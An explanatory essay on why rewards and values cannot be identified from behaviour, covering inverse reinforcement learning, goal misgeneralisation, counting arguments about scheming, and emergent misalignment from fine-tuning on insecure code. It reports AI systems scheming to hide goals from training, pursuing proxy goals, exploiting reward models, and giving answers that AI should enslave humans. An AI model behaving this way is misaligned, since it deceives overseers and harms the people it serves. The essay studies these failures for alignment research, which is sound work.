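A comparison also forces people to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two options are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other is safer. Developers usually discard such answers as mistakes, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives and learn a separate reward for each objective. This makes the rewards harder to identify, because comparisons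 in their setting determine a single reward up to an added constant but leave more undetermined when there are several. The designers also have to know in advance how many objectives there are.

### What extra information buys

Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another. Amin and Singh suppose that the learner can choose which environments a person acts in, keeping the states and actions the same but changing the odds of each outcome. In the drug example, it could vary the chance of a cure. If that chance is *p*, the drug is worth 10*p* to the patient who wants a cure, so she switches from physiotherapy to the drug once *p* passes 0.7. The patient with rewards of 5 and 5 never switches.

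Amin and Singh prove that a learner with complete control over the odds of each outcome needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to recover a person's rewards, though it can't resolve the harmless differences or rule out a constant reward. If the learner has to choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy method that always tries the most informative one next does nearly as well as possible. Their proofs assume that rewards belong to states and that the person acts optimally in every environment, even unfamiliar ones. Complete control over the odds is also hard to get, since nobody can make a drug work 70% of the time just to see what a patient would do.

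Even when a person helps a machine learn their values, the machine still needs to observe them in more than one environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an earlier proposal in which a human and a machine act together and the human can clear up the machine's uncertainty about the reward. They note that the proposal considers only one environment, and that the reward still cannot be identified there.

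The right environment for telling people's values apart may be one where they could learn something. Imagine two people who make decisions for elderly parents. One gives a 50% chance that only comfort matters and a 50% chance that only independence does. The other is sure that both matter equally. They make the same decisions, and both are perfectly rational. But if a convincing argument showed that only independence matters, the first would change her decisions and the second would not. An observer could tell them apart by whether they look for such arguments, but only in a setting where there are some to find.

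A recent result deals with disagreement between people. In a Gaussian reward model, each answer has a mean reward *m* and a spread *d*, which is large if people's opinions of the answer vary a lot. The chance that someone prefers the first of two answers is

Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)),

where Φ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves this chance unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. Unlimited comparisons therefore cannot fix either the scale or the zero point.

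Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that two more facts about each answer are enough. They call them anchors. Each anchor is a judgement of whether the answer passes a fixed threshold, such as "acceptable" or "good". Let τ₁ be the lower threshold and τ₂ the higher one, and convert the share of judgements that pass each into standard deviations, *z*₁ and *z*₂. Then

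*d* = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and *m* = τ₁ + *d* × *z*₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the first and 50% put it above the second, *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so the answer's mean and spread are both 2. If the shares for another answer are 84% and 16%, *z*₂ is −1, and its mean and spread are both 1. The same share of people find the two answers acceptable, but more people admire the first, and opinions of it vary more.

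In a simulation, the method recovered both quantities where comparisons alone did not, and it outperformed other reward models on four sets of real preference data. But Fang and colleagues had no human anchors for those datasets, so they generated the anchor labels with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. If those judges score flattery highly, the anchors will set the zero and the scale of a reward for flattery.

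Designers can also narrow the set by assuming that values have a simple structure. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time. For a noisily rational person who takes action *a* in state *s* at time *t* with probability π, the reward functions that fit are

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π + *v*(*s*) − δ × (average of *v* at the next state),

where *v* can be any function of state and time that is zero at the end. Each choice of *v* gives another reward function that explains the same behaviour. Shehab and colleagues pick the one that changes least often, and they have a fast method that is guaranteed to find it. Alternatively, they look for a reward built from as few underlying features as possible. Both methods gave accurate results in small grid worlds. There the researchers had chosen the true rewards, so they could check that the assumption suited them. Nobody can check this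 for a patient whose priorities may or may not shift from week to week.

### Values and the way people decide

All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. Even a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation still has to work out which planner and which reward function produced that behaviour.

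Behaviour alone cannot determine what a person values, even with unlimited data. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner (a rule for turning rewards into actions) that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a heart patient says he wants to get well but smokes every evening. Most people would say that he values his health and gives in to cravings, but other accounts predict his behaviour just as well.

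| Account | What he values | How he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | His health, and some pleasures | He plans fairly well but gives in to cravings |
| Rational | Doing exactly what he does: 1 for each act he performs, 0 for any other | He always takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | Avoiding exactly what he does: −1 for each act he performs, 0 for any other | He always takes the action with the lowest reward |
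| Indifferent | Nothing: 0 for every act | He follows a fixed list of habits |

Watching him in more environments will not help, because each account already includes what he would do in all of them. Amin and Singh's result differs because it assumes the person is rational everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that whatever a system in this position does, even if it plans for the worst case, its loss under some possible reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

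Scientists usually deal with too many theories by preferring simple ones, and one would expect the odd accounts in the table to be complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and argue that the odd accounts are among the simplest of all. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker does is a million bits long. No account of him can be much shorter, because running his planner on his reward function has to produce that same behaviour. The indifferent account needs the million bits plus a short instruction to ignore all rewards, say 50 bits. The intended account must also specify which of his acts are mistakes and how serious each one is. If that takes another 500 bits, a learner that halves an account's probability for every extra bit will favour the indifferent account by a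 factor of 2⁴⁵⁰. (These figures are invented, and the theorem supplies none.)

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first half of this, that the odd accounts are close to the shortest possible, for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The proof needs some such condition because one could always design a language in which the intended account is a single character. The second half, that the intended account is longer, is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that human judgements about rationality are full of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's biases would have to include such facts. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's view of his own values can change with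 the order of the questions.

Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity is not enough to identify the smoker's values. Reversing both the intended reward function and the planner gives an account in which he values illness and is bad at getting it. The two reversals cancel out, so this account predicts the same behaviour, and it takes only a few more bits to write down. A learner that relies on simplicity therefore has almost no reason to prefer the account in which he wants to get well.

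Several suggested repairs also fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent account, which has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the rational and anti-rational accounts. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow an account that combines the indifferent account for half of the smoker's life with the rational account for the other half.

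### Modest assumptions about people

People work out each other's preferences every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and see finding a small set of them as the way to make progress.

Three modest assumptions are enough to rule out the accounts in the table. If the smoker's values make some difference to what he does, the indifferent account is out. If he gets what he wants more often than he would by chance, that rules out both the anti-rational account and the one in which he wants to get ill but is bad at it. If he cares about results such as pain and breathlessness, instead of valuing each act for its own sake, the rational account is out too. But the three assumptions don't settle whether he gives in to cravings that he regrets or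 has thought it over and prefers smoking to a longer life, and these two accounts call for different help.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining a person's internal reasoning. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only two particular cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. If she wants Bob's money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has judged from his manner that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. But that works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Wentworth had the same worry about finding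 human values inside a trained network.

### Getting people wrong

In practice, designers nearly always make a much stronger assumption, that people are noisily rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists some of the ways this is false. For instance, people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and many dislike risk. A full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so some misspecification will always remain. A learner can also be wrong about which options were available. If a nurse gives a sedative because the pharmacy has run out of the proper medicine, a learner that doesn't know this will think she preferred the sedative. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that such errors can be catastrophic.

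*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that have a correct model of a person's irrationality with learners that always assume noisy rationality. In randomly generated environments and a driving simulation, the wrong assumption did far more damage to learning than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even helped. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward and misses a better one farther away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one, while a learner with the correct model does not, because the person never saw the distant reward.

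Choices also may not fully reveal the values of people who are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that her choices get close to the best on average over time, it can learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. It cannot learn how good the other options are, however long it watches. If it can instead assume that she becomes noisily rational as she learns, her occasional slips reveal those values too.

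A small error about people may or may not lead to a small error about their values. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that it is possible to construct a small bias in behaviour that makes the error in the inferred reward as large as one likes. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an idea of how this can happen. Solved for the gap between two rewards, it becomes

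*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)),

where *P* is the share of people who prefer the first option. If *P* rises from 50% to 51%, the gap grows by only 0.04. If *P* rises from 99% to 99.99%, also a change of about one percentage point, the gap doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and it has no upper limit as *P* approaches 100%.

Hong and Bhatia also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate report experiments in which a more accurate model of behaviour reduced the error in the reward. A better model of the person can therefore help even if it never becomes perfect. Collecting more choices under the same false assumption does not bring this improvement, just as more labels from the hospital supervisor did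 not bring the learner closer to welfare.

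## Which of the fitting hypotheses does a learning system pick, and what changes its pick?

Armstrong and Mindermann's smoker example shows that a preference for simple accounts cannot by itself identify what someone values. When the seriously ill patient arrives, the care assistant will still either arrange the treatment or give the sedative, even though its three training pairs fit both choices. Its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one fitting hypothesis to another, decides which it does. Designers choose part of this bias, for example by deciding which features the system can represent. Much of the rest comes from the training procedure, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, making some rules easier to reach than others.

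Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. For two hypotheses *h*₁ and *h*₂ and some data *D*,

P(*h*₁ | *D*) / P(*h*₂ | *D*) = [P(*D* | *h*₁) / P(*D* | *h*₂)] × [P(*h*₁) / P(*h*₂)].

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the data. The first bracket compares how well they predicted the data (their likelihoods), and the second is the odds beforehand (the prior). "Maximise welfare" and "maximise approval" both predict all of the care assistant's labels with certainty, so the first bracket equals 1. A learner that initially favoured approval by 3 to 1 will still favour it by 3 to 1, however many pairs of the same kind it sees.

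Most neural networks don't store odds like these. But if engineers trained the same network many times and it usually ended up following the approval rule, its training would be acting like a prior in favour of approval.

### Learning a word from three horses

People face a similar choice between hypotheses whenever they learn a word. In *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum (2011) asks why a child who has seen three different kinds of horse applies the word "horse" to all horses and nothing else. "All horses except Clydesdales" and "all animals" also fit the examples.

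Tenenbaum explains the learner's pick using both the likelihood and the prior in Bayes' rule. When a learner sees three examples of a word and all are horses, narrower hypotheses about its meaning have a higher likelihood, because three horses would be a suspicious coincidence if the word covered every animal. Hypotheses that describe a coherent category also have a higher prior, because common words usually refer to such categories. Only "all horses" has both a high likelihood and a high prior.

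To see how the two effects combine, suppose the child's world contains 1,000 animals, including 100 horses, of which 10 are Clydesdales. If each example is a random pick from the *N* animals that the word covers, the likelihood of three particular examples is (1/*N*)³.

| Possible meaning of "horse" | Animals covered | Prior | Likelihood, in millionths | Probability after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
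| All horses | 100 | 49.5% | 1 | 97.2% |
| All horses except Clydesdales | 90 | 1% | 1.37 | 2.7% |
| All animals | 1,000 | 49.5% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

"All horses except Clydesdales" has a much lower prior than "all horses" because of its odd exception, but each example horse that isn't a Clydesdale makes it slightly more probable relative to "all horses". After 38 such horses in a row, it would become the more probable of the two. So the child's prior lets them choose a meaning from little data, and enough data can still change that choice.

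The care assistant can't use this kind of evidence. The child assumes that the examples were drawn from the things the word refers to, so the absence of Clydesdales is evidence about what the word means. The assistant's designers picked situations first and labelled them afterwards. The lack of sedated patients in the training pairs reflects which situations the designers thought of, and all three rules give the labels the same likelihood.

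### Do the wrong rules win by sheer number?

Countless rules can fit the same data, and only a few of them are the intended one, so a learner might seem almost certain to pick a wrong rule. The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a strong version of this argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). He compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both. The date has now passed, but the example works with any later date, and there are infinitely many. Arvan concludes that researchers can never establish that a model is aligned, and that safety tests give only an illusion of alignment.

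The example resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

Arvan is right that no finite set of tests can rule out every rival, but even infinitely many rivals can have little total probability. A learner could give 99% to "always tell the truth" and divide the remaining 1% among rivals with different dates, with 0.5% for the earliest, 0.25% for the next, and so on. Arvan's argument therefore rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that misalignment is likely. He argues for that separately, on the grounds that a model with other goals would do best to hide them until it could act on them.

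Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a related argument about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. The argument is that many different goals could lead to scheming and few could lead to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right is

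19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems. By the logic of counting, the network should have learned one of them, but it went on to solve problems it hadn't seen.

Networks can represent the bad functions too. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained normally on the same data scored 98.5% on new data, even though bad solutions lay close to the path training took. Training evidently favours some fitting functions very strongly over others.

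That is good evidence against a system learning rules that behave sensibly on the training data and wildly elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the care assistant's problem, because the unseen additions were the same kind of problem as those used in training, much as the tank researchers' held-back photographs came from the same two days. "Maximise approval" would also pass a test made of ordinary hospital cases. It isn't a contrived rule like lying after a certain date, so a bias towards simple, regular rules may do nothing to remove it. Belrose and Pope also cite findings that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different, but training performance can be a good predictor across many such sets and still fail to predict what happens in the one situation where welfare and approval call for different actions.

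Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a precise inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. Fodor thought natural selection could not make the frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, and that there may be no further fact about its "real" target. This seems enough for a frog in its usual pond. But if someone throws black pellets into the pond, the descriptions "aims at flies" and "aims at small black dots" predict different behavior, whether or not either was ever the frog's true goal.

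### Counting with weights

Several commenters on the essay defended a corrected version of counting, which counts settings of the network's weights instead of functions. A simple function constrains few of the weights and leaves the others free, so many settings produce it. In a toy network with 20 on-off weights, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce a function that fixes 5 weights, while only 2⁵ = 32 produce one that fixes 15. Counting settings therefore favours the simpler function in this example by 1,024 to 1. Unlike counting functions, it doesn't predict that networks will fail at addition.

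The commenters disagreed about what follows for goals. One argued that under any plausible weighting, the unwanted rules that fit the data far outweigh the wanted ones. Another replied that this argument would also rule out successes such as image recognition, and assistants that follow instructions in many languages after instruction training only in English. A third thought goals differed from these cases because of scheming. If a system is capable enough to work out what its trainers want and is determined to pass, it can give the right answers with any goal, so the labels don't favor one goal over another. The same commenter accepted that the simple game-playing agents in the usual experiments are far from capable of this.

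A counting argument depends on what you choose to count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick the chord. It is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three methods seem fair, and "random" doesn't specify which to use.

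The care assistant has the same problem. Its feasible set contains every reward function with α + β + γ > 0, but it arranges the treatment only under those with α > β + γ. The share of the set that meets this second condition depends on how one spreads probability over the weights.

| Way of spreading probability | Share that choose the treatment |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all directions of (α, β, γ) that fit the labels | 39% |
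| Equally over the three pure rules in the original table | 33% |
| Evenly over positive weights that add up to 1 | 25% |
| Evenly over each weight between 0 and 1 | 17% |

None of these figures is the correct one, but the treatment is in the minority in each. A reader of the post argued similarly that there may be no single right way to measure the space of goals an AI system could have, but that friendly goals take up very little of it on almost any measure. The author replied with an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily because it selects for them. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but said the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how engineers train these systems.

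### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have tested which goal a learner picks by training it on data that fit two goals, then testing it where the goals call for different behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralisation as a case in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward its designers intended. The definition excludes agents that fail because they have lost their skills.

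In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places to separate the two goals. Their other games separated different pairs of goals.

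| Game | What was constant in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was at the right-hand end | The coin could be anywhere within reach | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | The target was both yellow and a line | The maze held a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
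| Keys and chests | There were twice as many chests as keys | There were twice as many keys as chests | Tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. When keys were scarce, grabbing every key it saw worked well. But it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, so it kept grabbing them even when there were more than it could use.

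Langosco and colleagues expected agents to pick goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. "Go right" fits this expectation, since the agent can follow it without recognising a coin. The choice of colour over shape would have been harder to foresee, because both features marked the target equally well. Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts and saw consistent behaviour in each game, so the behaviour reflected a steady bias in the learner. They also found that two parts of the same CoinRun agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chooses actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimates future reward had learned to value a location.

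In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and more such levels helped further. An agent that always ran to the right could miss the reward in those levels, so the two goals no longer fitted the training data equally well. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the agents learned the natural rule even though they could have learned a bizarre one that matched the few unusual levels without generalising to other coins.

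The agents' behavior was harder to change in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a patch around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the patch. Performance improved, but agents kept using location as a guide until the patch was quite large. One likely reason for the difference is that heading for the corner still works well when the patch is slightly larger, while going right does not reach a coin at the left of a level.

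Success rates can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a coin often lies on the way to the end. The 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, and that agent was seen moving straight past coins. Another agent in the same work kept learning in the test levels without receiving any reward information there. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Unlabelled experience of the new situation can therefore help, at least in a game where the only other candidate goal is the end of the level.

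The games don't show how often misgeneralisation happens in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives further examples, including some with language models, but acknowledges that researchers designed many of them to demonstrate the failure. It notes that more than one goal is possible and that inductive bias will usually make one much more likely, but that the idea of misgeneralisation alone isn't enough to predict which one a learner will pick. Training on more varied levels also prevented the failure in the paper's own CoinRun test, but designers may struggle to foresee which kinds of variety matter.

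A hypothetical example in the same paper shows why. An assistant learns to schedule Alice's meetings during a period when she always likes to meet in restaurants. If it has learned "book restaurants", it may go on booking them after a pandemic starts, and may even talk Alice out of a video call, although it knows she would prefer one. There was no pandemic during training, and many other background conditions that the designers had no reason to vary also stayed the same.

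### When the choice depends on chance

CoinRun agents made the same choice from different random starts, but reward models for language systems can differ much more. Their differences can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes accidents of training such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Helping or Herding?* (Berant, 2023) compares reward models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but gave very different rewards when developers used them to train a language model. This happens because of distribution shift. The language model learns to produce answers that its reward model rates highly, and these may be unlike any that people compared for the training data. Training a language model against one reward model could therefore fail to improve its answers according to another trained on the same data.

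A language model trained against a single reward model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose three reward models each give an ordinary answer 3 points, but give a strange answer 8, 0 and −2. A system trained on the first alone would favour the strange answer, while one trained on the average of all three would favour the ordinary answer, which averages 3 points to the strange answer's 2.

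Berant found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members differed in the seed used for pretraining (the long first stage of learning from text) as well as the seed for the later training on human comparisons. This suggests that part of a model's inductive bias comes from chance events in pretraining, and that models with a common pretraining share that part. Even the more varied ensembles failed on some answers because all their members made similar mistakes. If the three models above each gave the strange answer 8 points, averaging would not lower its score. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the intended hypothesis, since a shared bias may have led them all to a rival.

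### Broad lessons from narrow training

Large language models start with a great deal of knowledge about people, so later training can pick out a whole character from a few examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly towards people". On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended harmful acts or said that AI should enslave humans.

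In a control experiment that helps explain the result, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The code no longer suggested an assistant with bad intentions. In terms of Bayes' rule, a malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to write hidden flaws, but either is likely to write flaws requested for a class.

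For some models, "give bad advice" is an easier rule to learn than "give bad medical advice", even when the narrower rule describes the training data more exactly. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to give bad advice in one field, such as medicine. To produce a model that gave bad advice only in that field, they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model drifted back to the general rule. The general rule also fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less.

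The broad lesson a model learns can also be one that isn't about morality. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as an important recent invention. A narrower rule, "use old names for birds", would have fitted every training example.

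Tenenbaum's child also prefers a broad, coherent category to one with odd exceptions. Such a preference in a model could help or hinder its designers. A model trained on a few hundred examples of an assistant being considerate may become considerate in general. But if the labels occasionally reward flattery, the model may instead learn to please people, and the same preference would lead it to do so in general.

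### Changing the pick without new labels

The security-class experiment suggests a method called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they don't want the model to learn, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In a simple test, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model later wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

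For the care assistant, this might mean adding the instruction "choose whatever the supervisor will approve of" to the supervisor's examples. The assistant could then treat her mistakes as obedience to that instruction. But the designers would first have to know that approval was the rival account. The instruction also gives the assistant practice in seeking approval when told to, which could be a problem if somebody later tells it to.

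Researchers can also interfere with the concepts inside a model. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, look for directions in a network's activity that are linked to unwanted concepts and remove them during fine-tuning. If *x* is the network's activity at some point and *v* is a direction of length 1, the change is

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*,

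which takes away the part of *x* that lies along *v*. Because training can't use the concept to fit the examples, it has to find another solution. On the insecure-code task this cut misaligned answers about tenfold, without making the model worse at the task itself and without changing the training data.

A commenter on Wentworth's post had wondered about similarly hiding the concepts of what people say about their values. The results give that idea some support, but the researchers already knew about the rival they tested and could find it inside the network. Removing "approval" could also damage a partly overlapping concept of welfare.

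A more general approach is to change how the learner groups situations. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, ask whether a system learns values better when its judgments of similarity match people's. After a penalty for stealing candy, a robot should also become less willing to do things that people consider similar.

Their simplest formula shows how this works. Suppose a learner has ratings *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two actions and wants to predict the rating of a new one. Let *c* be the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, *p* the similarity of the old ones to each other, and 1 the similarity of any action to itself. The prediction is

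*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*).

If both old actions have a rating of −10 and *p* is 0.6, a learner with *c* = 0.8 predicts −10 for the new action, while one with *c* = 0.08 predicts −1. Both learners were given the same ratings and differ only in the similarity they assign between actions.

To test this, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions and asked people to rate them from 0 to 100 for morality and for nine other qualities, such as fairness and honesty. They used a range of language models to measure how similar the actions were to each other. A simple learner used each model's similarities to learn ratings for 25 of the actions by trying them out, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the learner usually did. For morality, the correlation between this closeness and the average rating of the learner's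 choices among the new actions was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues compared only the similarities between old and new actions, which the learner uses to apply what it learned to the new ones. For difficulty, however, more human-like similarities did not reliably help learners predict ratings of new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people differ too much in what they find hard.

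They also tried a deliberately silly measure, which treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. While learning about morality, a learner using this measure made about 594 bad choices in 1,000, compared with about 38 for a learner using human similarity judgements. When the reward was the length of the description, the silly measure worked better. A bias helps only if it suits what is being learned, and in the morality task human judgements of similarity suited human judgements of value.

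This experiment was small, with 50 actions and ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and it did not use the ratings to test the intended hypothesis against a rival. People may judge a contented, sedated patient similar to a contented, healthy one. A learner that shared this judgement would be more humanlike but no more likely to choose the treatment.

Designers can also write down what they mean. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave a language model a short list of principles and had it use them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. The care assistant's designers could write that a patient's comments matter only as evidence of the patient's health. A system that can apply this sentence to new cases can distinguish the treatment from the sedative without labelled examples of either.

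Arvan objects that a model may learn a misaligned reading of any goal, including "what's best for humanity". He mentions the film *I, Robot*, in which a machine tries to enslave people to protect them from one another. As with his changing dates, the number of possible misreadings doesn't show that a model will adopt one. But some misreadings are simple and fit the data well. For example, if people judge whether the assistant has followed a written principle, "do what the principle means" and "do what the judges will think it means" may agree on every case the judges check.

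## How can a system find the questions that separate the hypotheses?

When two rules agree on every case that people have checked, a system could look for a case where they differ and ask about it. A reader proposed something like this below Steiner's post *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*. They had been arguing about generalisation, which is how a learner extends what it has learned to cases outside its training data. The reader expected better learning algorithms to solve this for values, as they would for everything else. Steiner replied that no data set determines how to generalise from it. For example, image recognition improves with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout favours smooth boundaries between categories, which engineers already know are usually the ones they want. For values, Steiner thought people would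 have to do "hard, complicated work" to supply the information that picks out one generalisation.

The reader answered that people's share of the work could be easy, and described a procedure:

1. The system finds every generalisation from its data that seems reasonable.
2. It constructs examples on which these generalisations give different answers.
3. It asks people about the examples until it can be reasonably confident about what they want it to do in the situation at hand.

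John Maxwell made much the same suggestion to Wentworth. Machine learning researchers call the general approach active learning. In value learning, active querying means letting the learner choose which questions to ask people, so that the answers rule out as many hypotheses as possible.

The system can stop asking before it has found the one true account of human values. If all the care assistant's remaining rules favour cleaning an infected wound, it can do so without identifying which rule is right. The reader likewise said that a system can manage with imperfect generalisation if it detects when its models might not apply and asks at that point.

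Constructing the examples is easy when there are only three rules to separate. Welfare, stated satisfaction and approval can each be 0 or 1, so there are eight possible outcomes and 28 pairs of outcomes. In 19 of the pairs, one outcome is at least as good as the other on all three measures, so no two rules favour opposite options. The other nine pairs can separate rules, including both versions of the sedation case, and a program could list them instantly. Finding the rules is much harder, but it helps to see first what a system could do if it already had them.

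### Halving the set

Jessica Taylor's post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* explains why a learner benefits from choosing its own questions. The usual guarantee is that a learner that does well in training will do nearly as well on new cases, but only if they come from the same source. Online learning, in which the learner finds out the right answer after each guess, offers a stronger guarantee that can hold even if an opponent picks the cases. Suppose one of 1,000 hypotheses is right and the learner always gives the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses support. Each mistake rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. But nobody can tell when the mistakes will happen, and Taylor points out that one of them could affect a pivotal decision.

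An active learner can eliminate hypotheses by asking questions instead of by making mistakes. It finds a case on which half its hypotheses give one answer and half give the other, asks a person, and discards the half that gave the wrong answer. If it starts with *N* hypotheses, *N*/2*ᵏ* remain after *k* questions, so it needs about log₂ *N* questions, or about 10 for 1,000 hypotheses and 20 for a million. Taylor adds that the learner won't need many more questions if people sometimes answer wrongly.

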